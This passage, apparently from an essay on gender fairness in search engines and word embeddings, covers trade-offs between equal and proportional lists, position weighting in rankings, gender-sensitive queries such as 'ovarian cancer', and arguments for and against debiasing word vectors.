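| Equal numbers | 5 | 5 | 5.6% | 50% |

If nine in ten qualified nurses are women, a list with equal numbers of men and women gives each man nine times the chance each woman has of appearing. A list that matches the qualified candidates gives everyone the same chance, but it also reinforces readers' belief that nurses are women. The better choice depends on which harm matters more. Matching the candidates seems fairer when a place on the list can lead to a job, while the case for equal numbers is stronger on a page that introduces children to different careers.

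Even a balanced list may not be neutral in its language. In an artificial collection of sentences about jobs, Fabris and colleagues found that GSR correlated strongly with the percentage of stereotyped sentences (0.92). But a list with equal numbers of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences could still have a GSR above or below zero.

Identical pages raise a different problem, because one of them has to come first. GSR gives first place a weight of 1 and second place a weight of 0.63. By those weights, John gets 59% more attention than Mary if he always comes first. Rekabsaz and colleagues cite work by Biega and others that aims for fairness by making each person's total attention over many searches proportional to their total relevance. Putting John or Mary first at random, with equal probability, would give each an average weight of 0.815 without making the results less relevant.

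For some queries, gender should affect the results. Chen and colleagues say, for example, that documents about women should rank higher for "ovarian cancer" and "pregnancy", but that gender should make no difference for "how to become CEO". Many queries fall between these cases. Osteoporosis is more common in women, but a man who has it needs articles that apply to him. Rekabsaz and colleagues include "how do i figure my normal bmi" among their sensitive queries, reasoning that results about women would suggest that weight matters more for them.

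A single setting for all searches is therefore a poor solution. Backpack's weights can be adjusted while the ranker is running, so a search engine could in principle keep gender at full strength for "ovarian cancer" and reduce it for "how to become CEO". It would first have to classify the queries correctly, and Afzali and colleagues did not test this. Chen and colleagues deliberately do not define the desired behaviour, and want researchers, practitioners and regulators to discuss it.

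Some people object to debiasing word vectors, arguing that the vectors merely reflect a biased society and that society should change instead. Bolukbasi and colleagues reply that computer systems increasingly depend on word vectors, so debiased vectors could help to change society in a small way. They add that machine learning should at least not amplify the bias.

The objection has some merit when a list hides a real imbalance. If half the electricians on a page are women, readers may not realise how few women enter the trade. But the objection doesn't apply to correcting a ranking that puts John's page above Mary's, because the two pages differ only in the name and contain no fact about society that would justify the difference.
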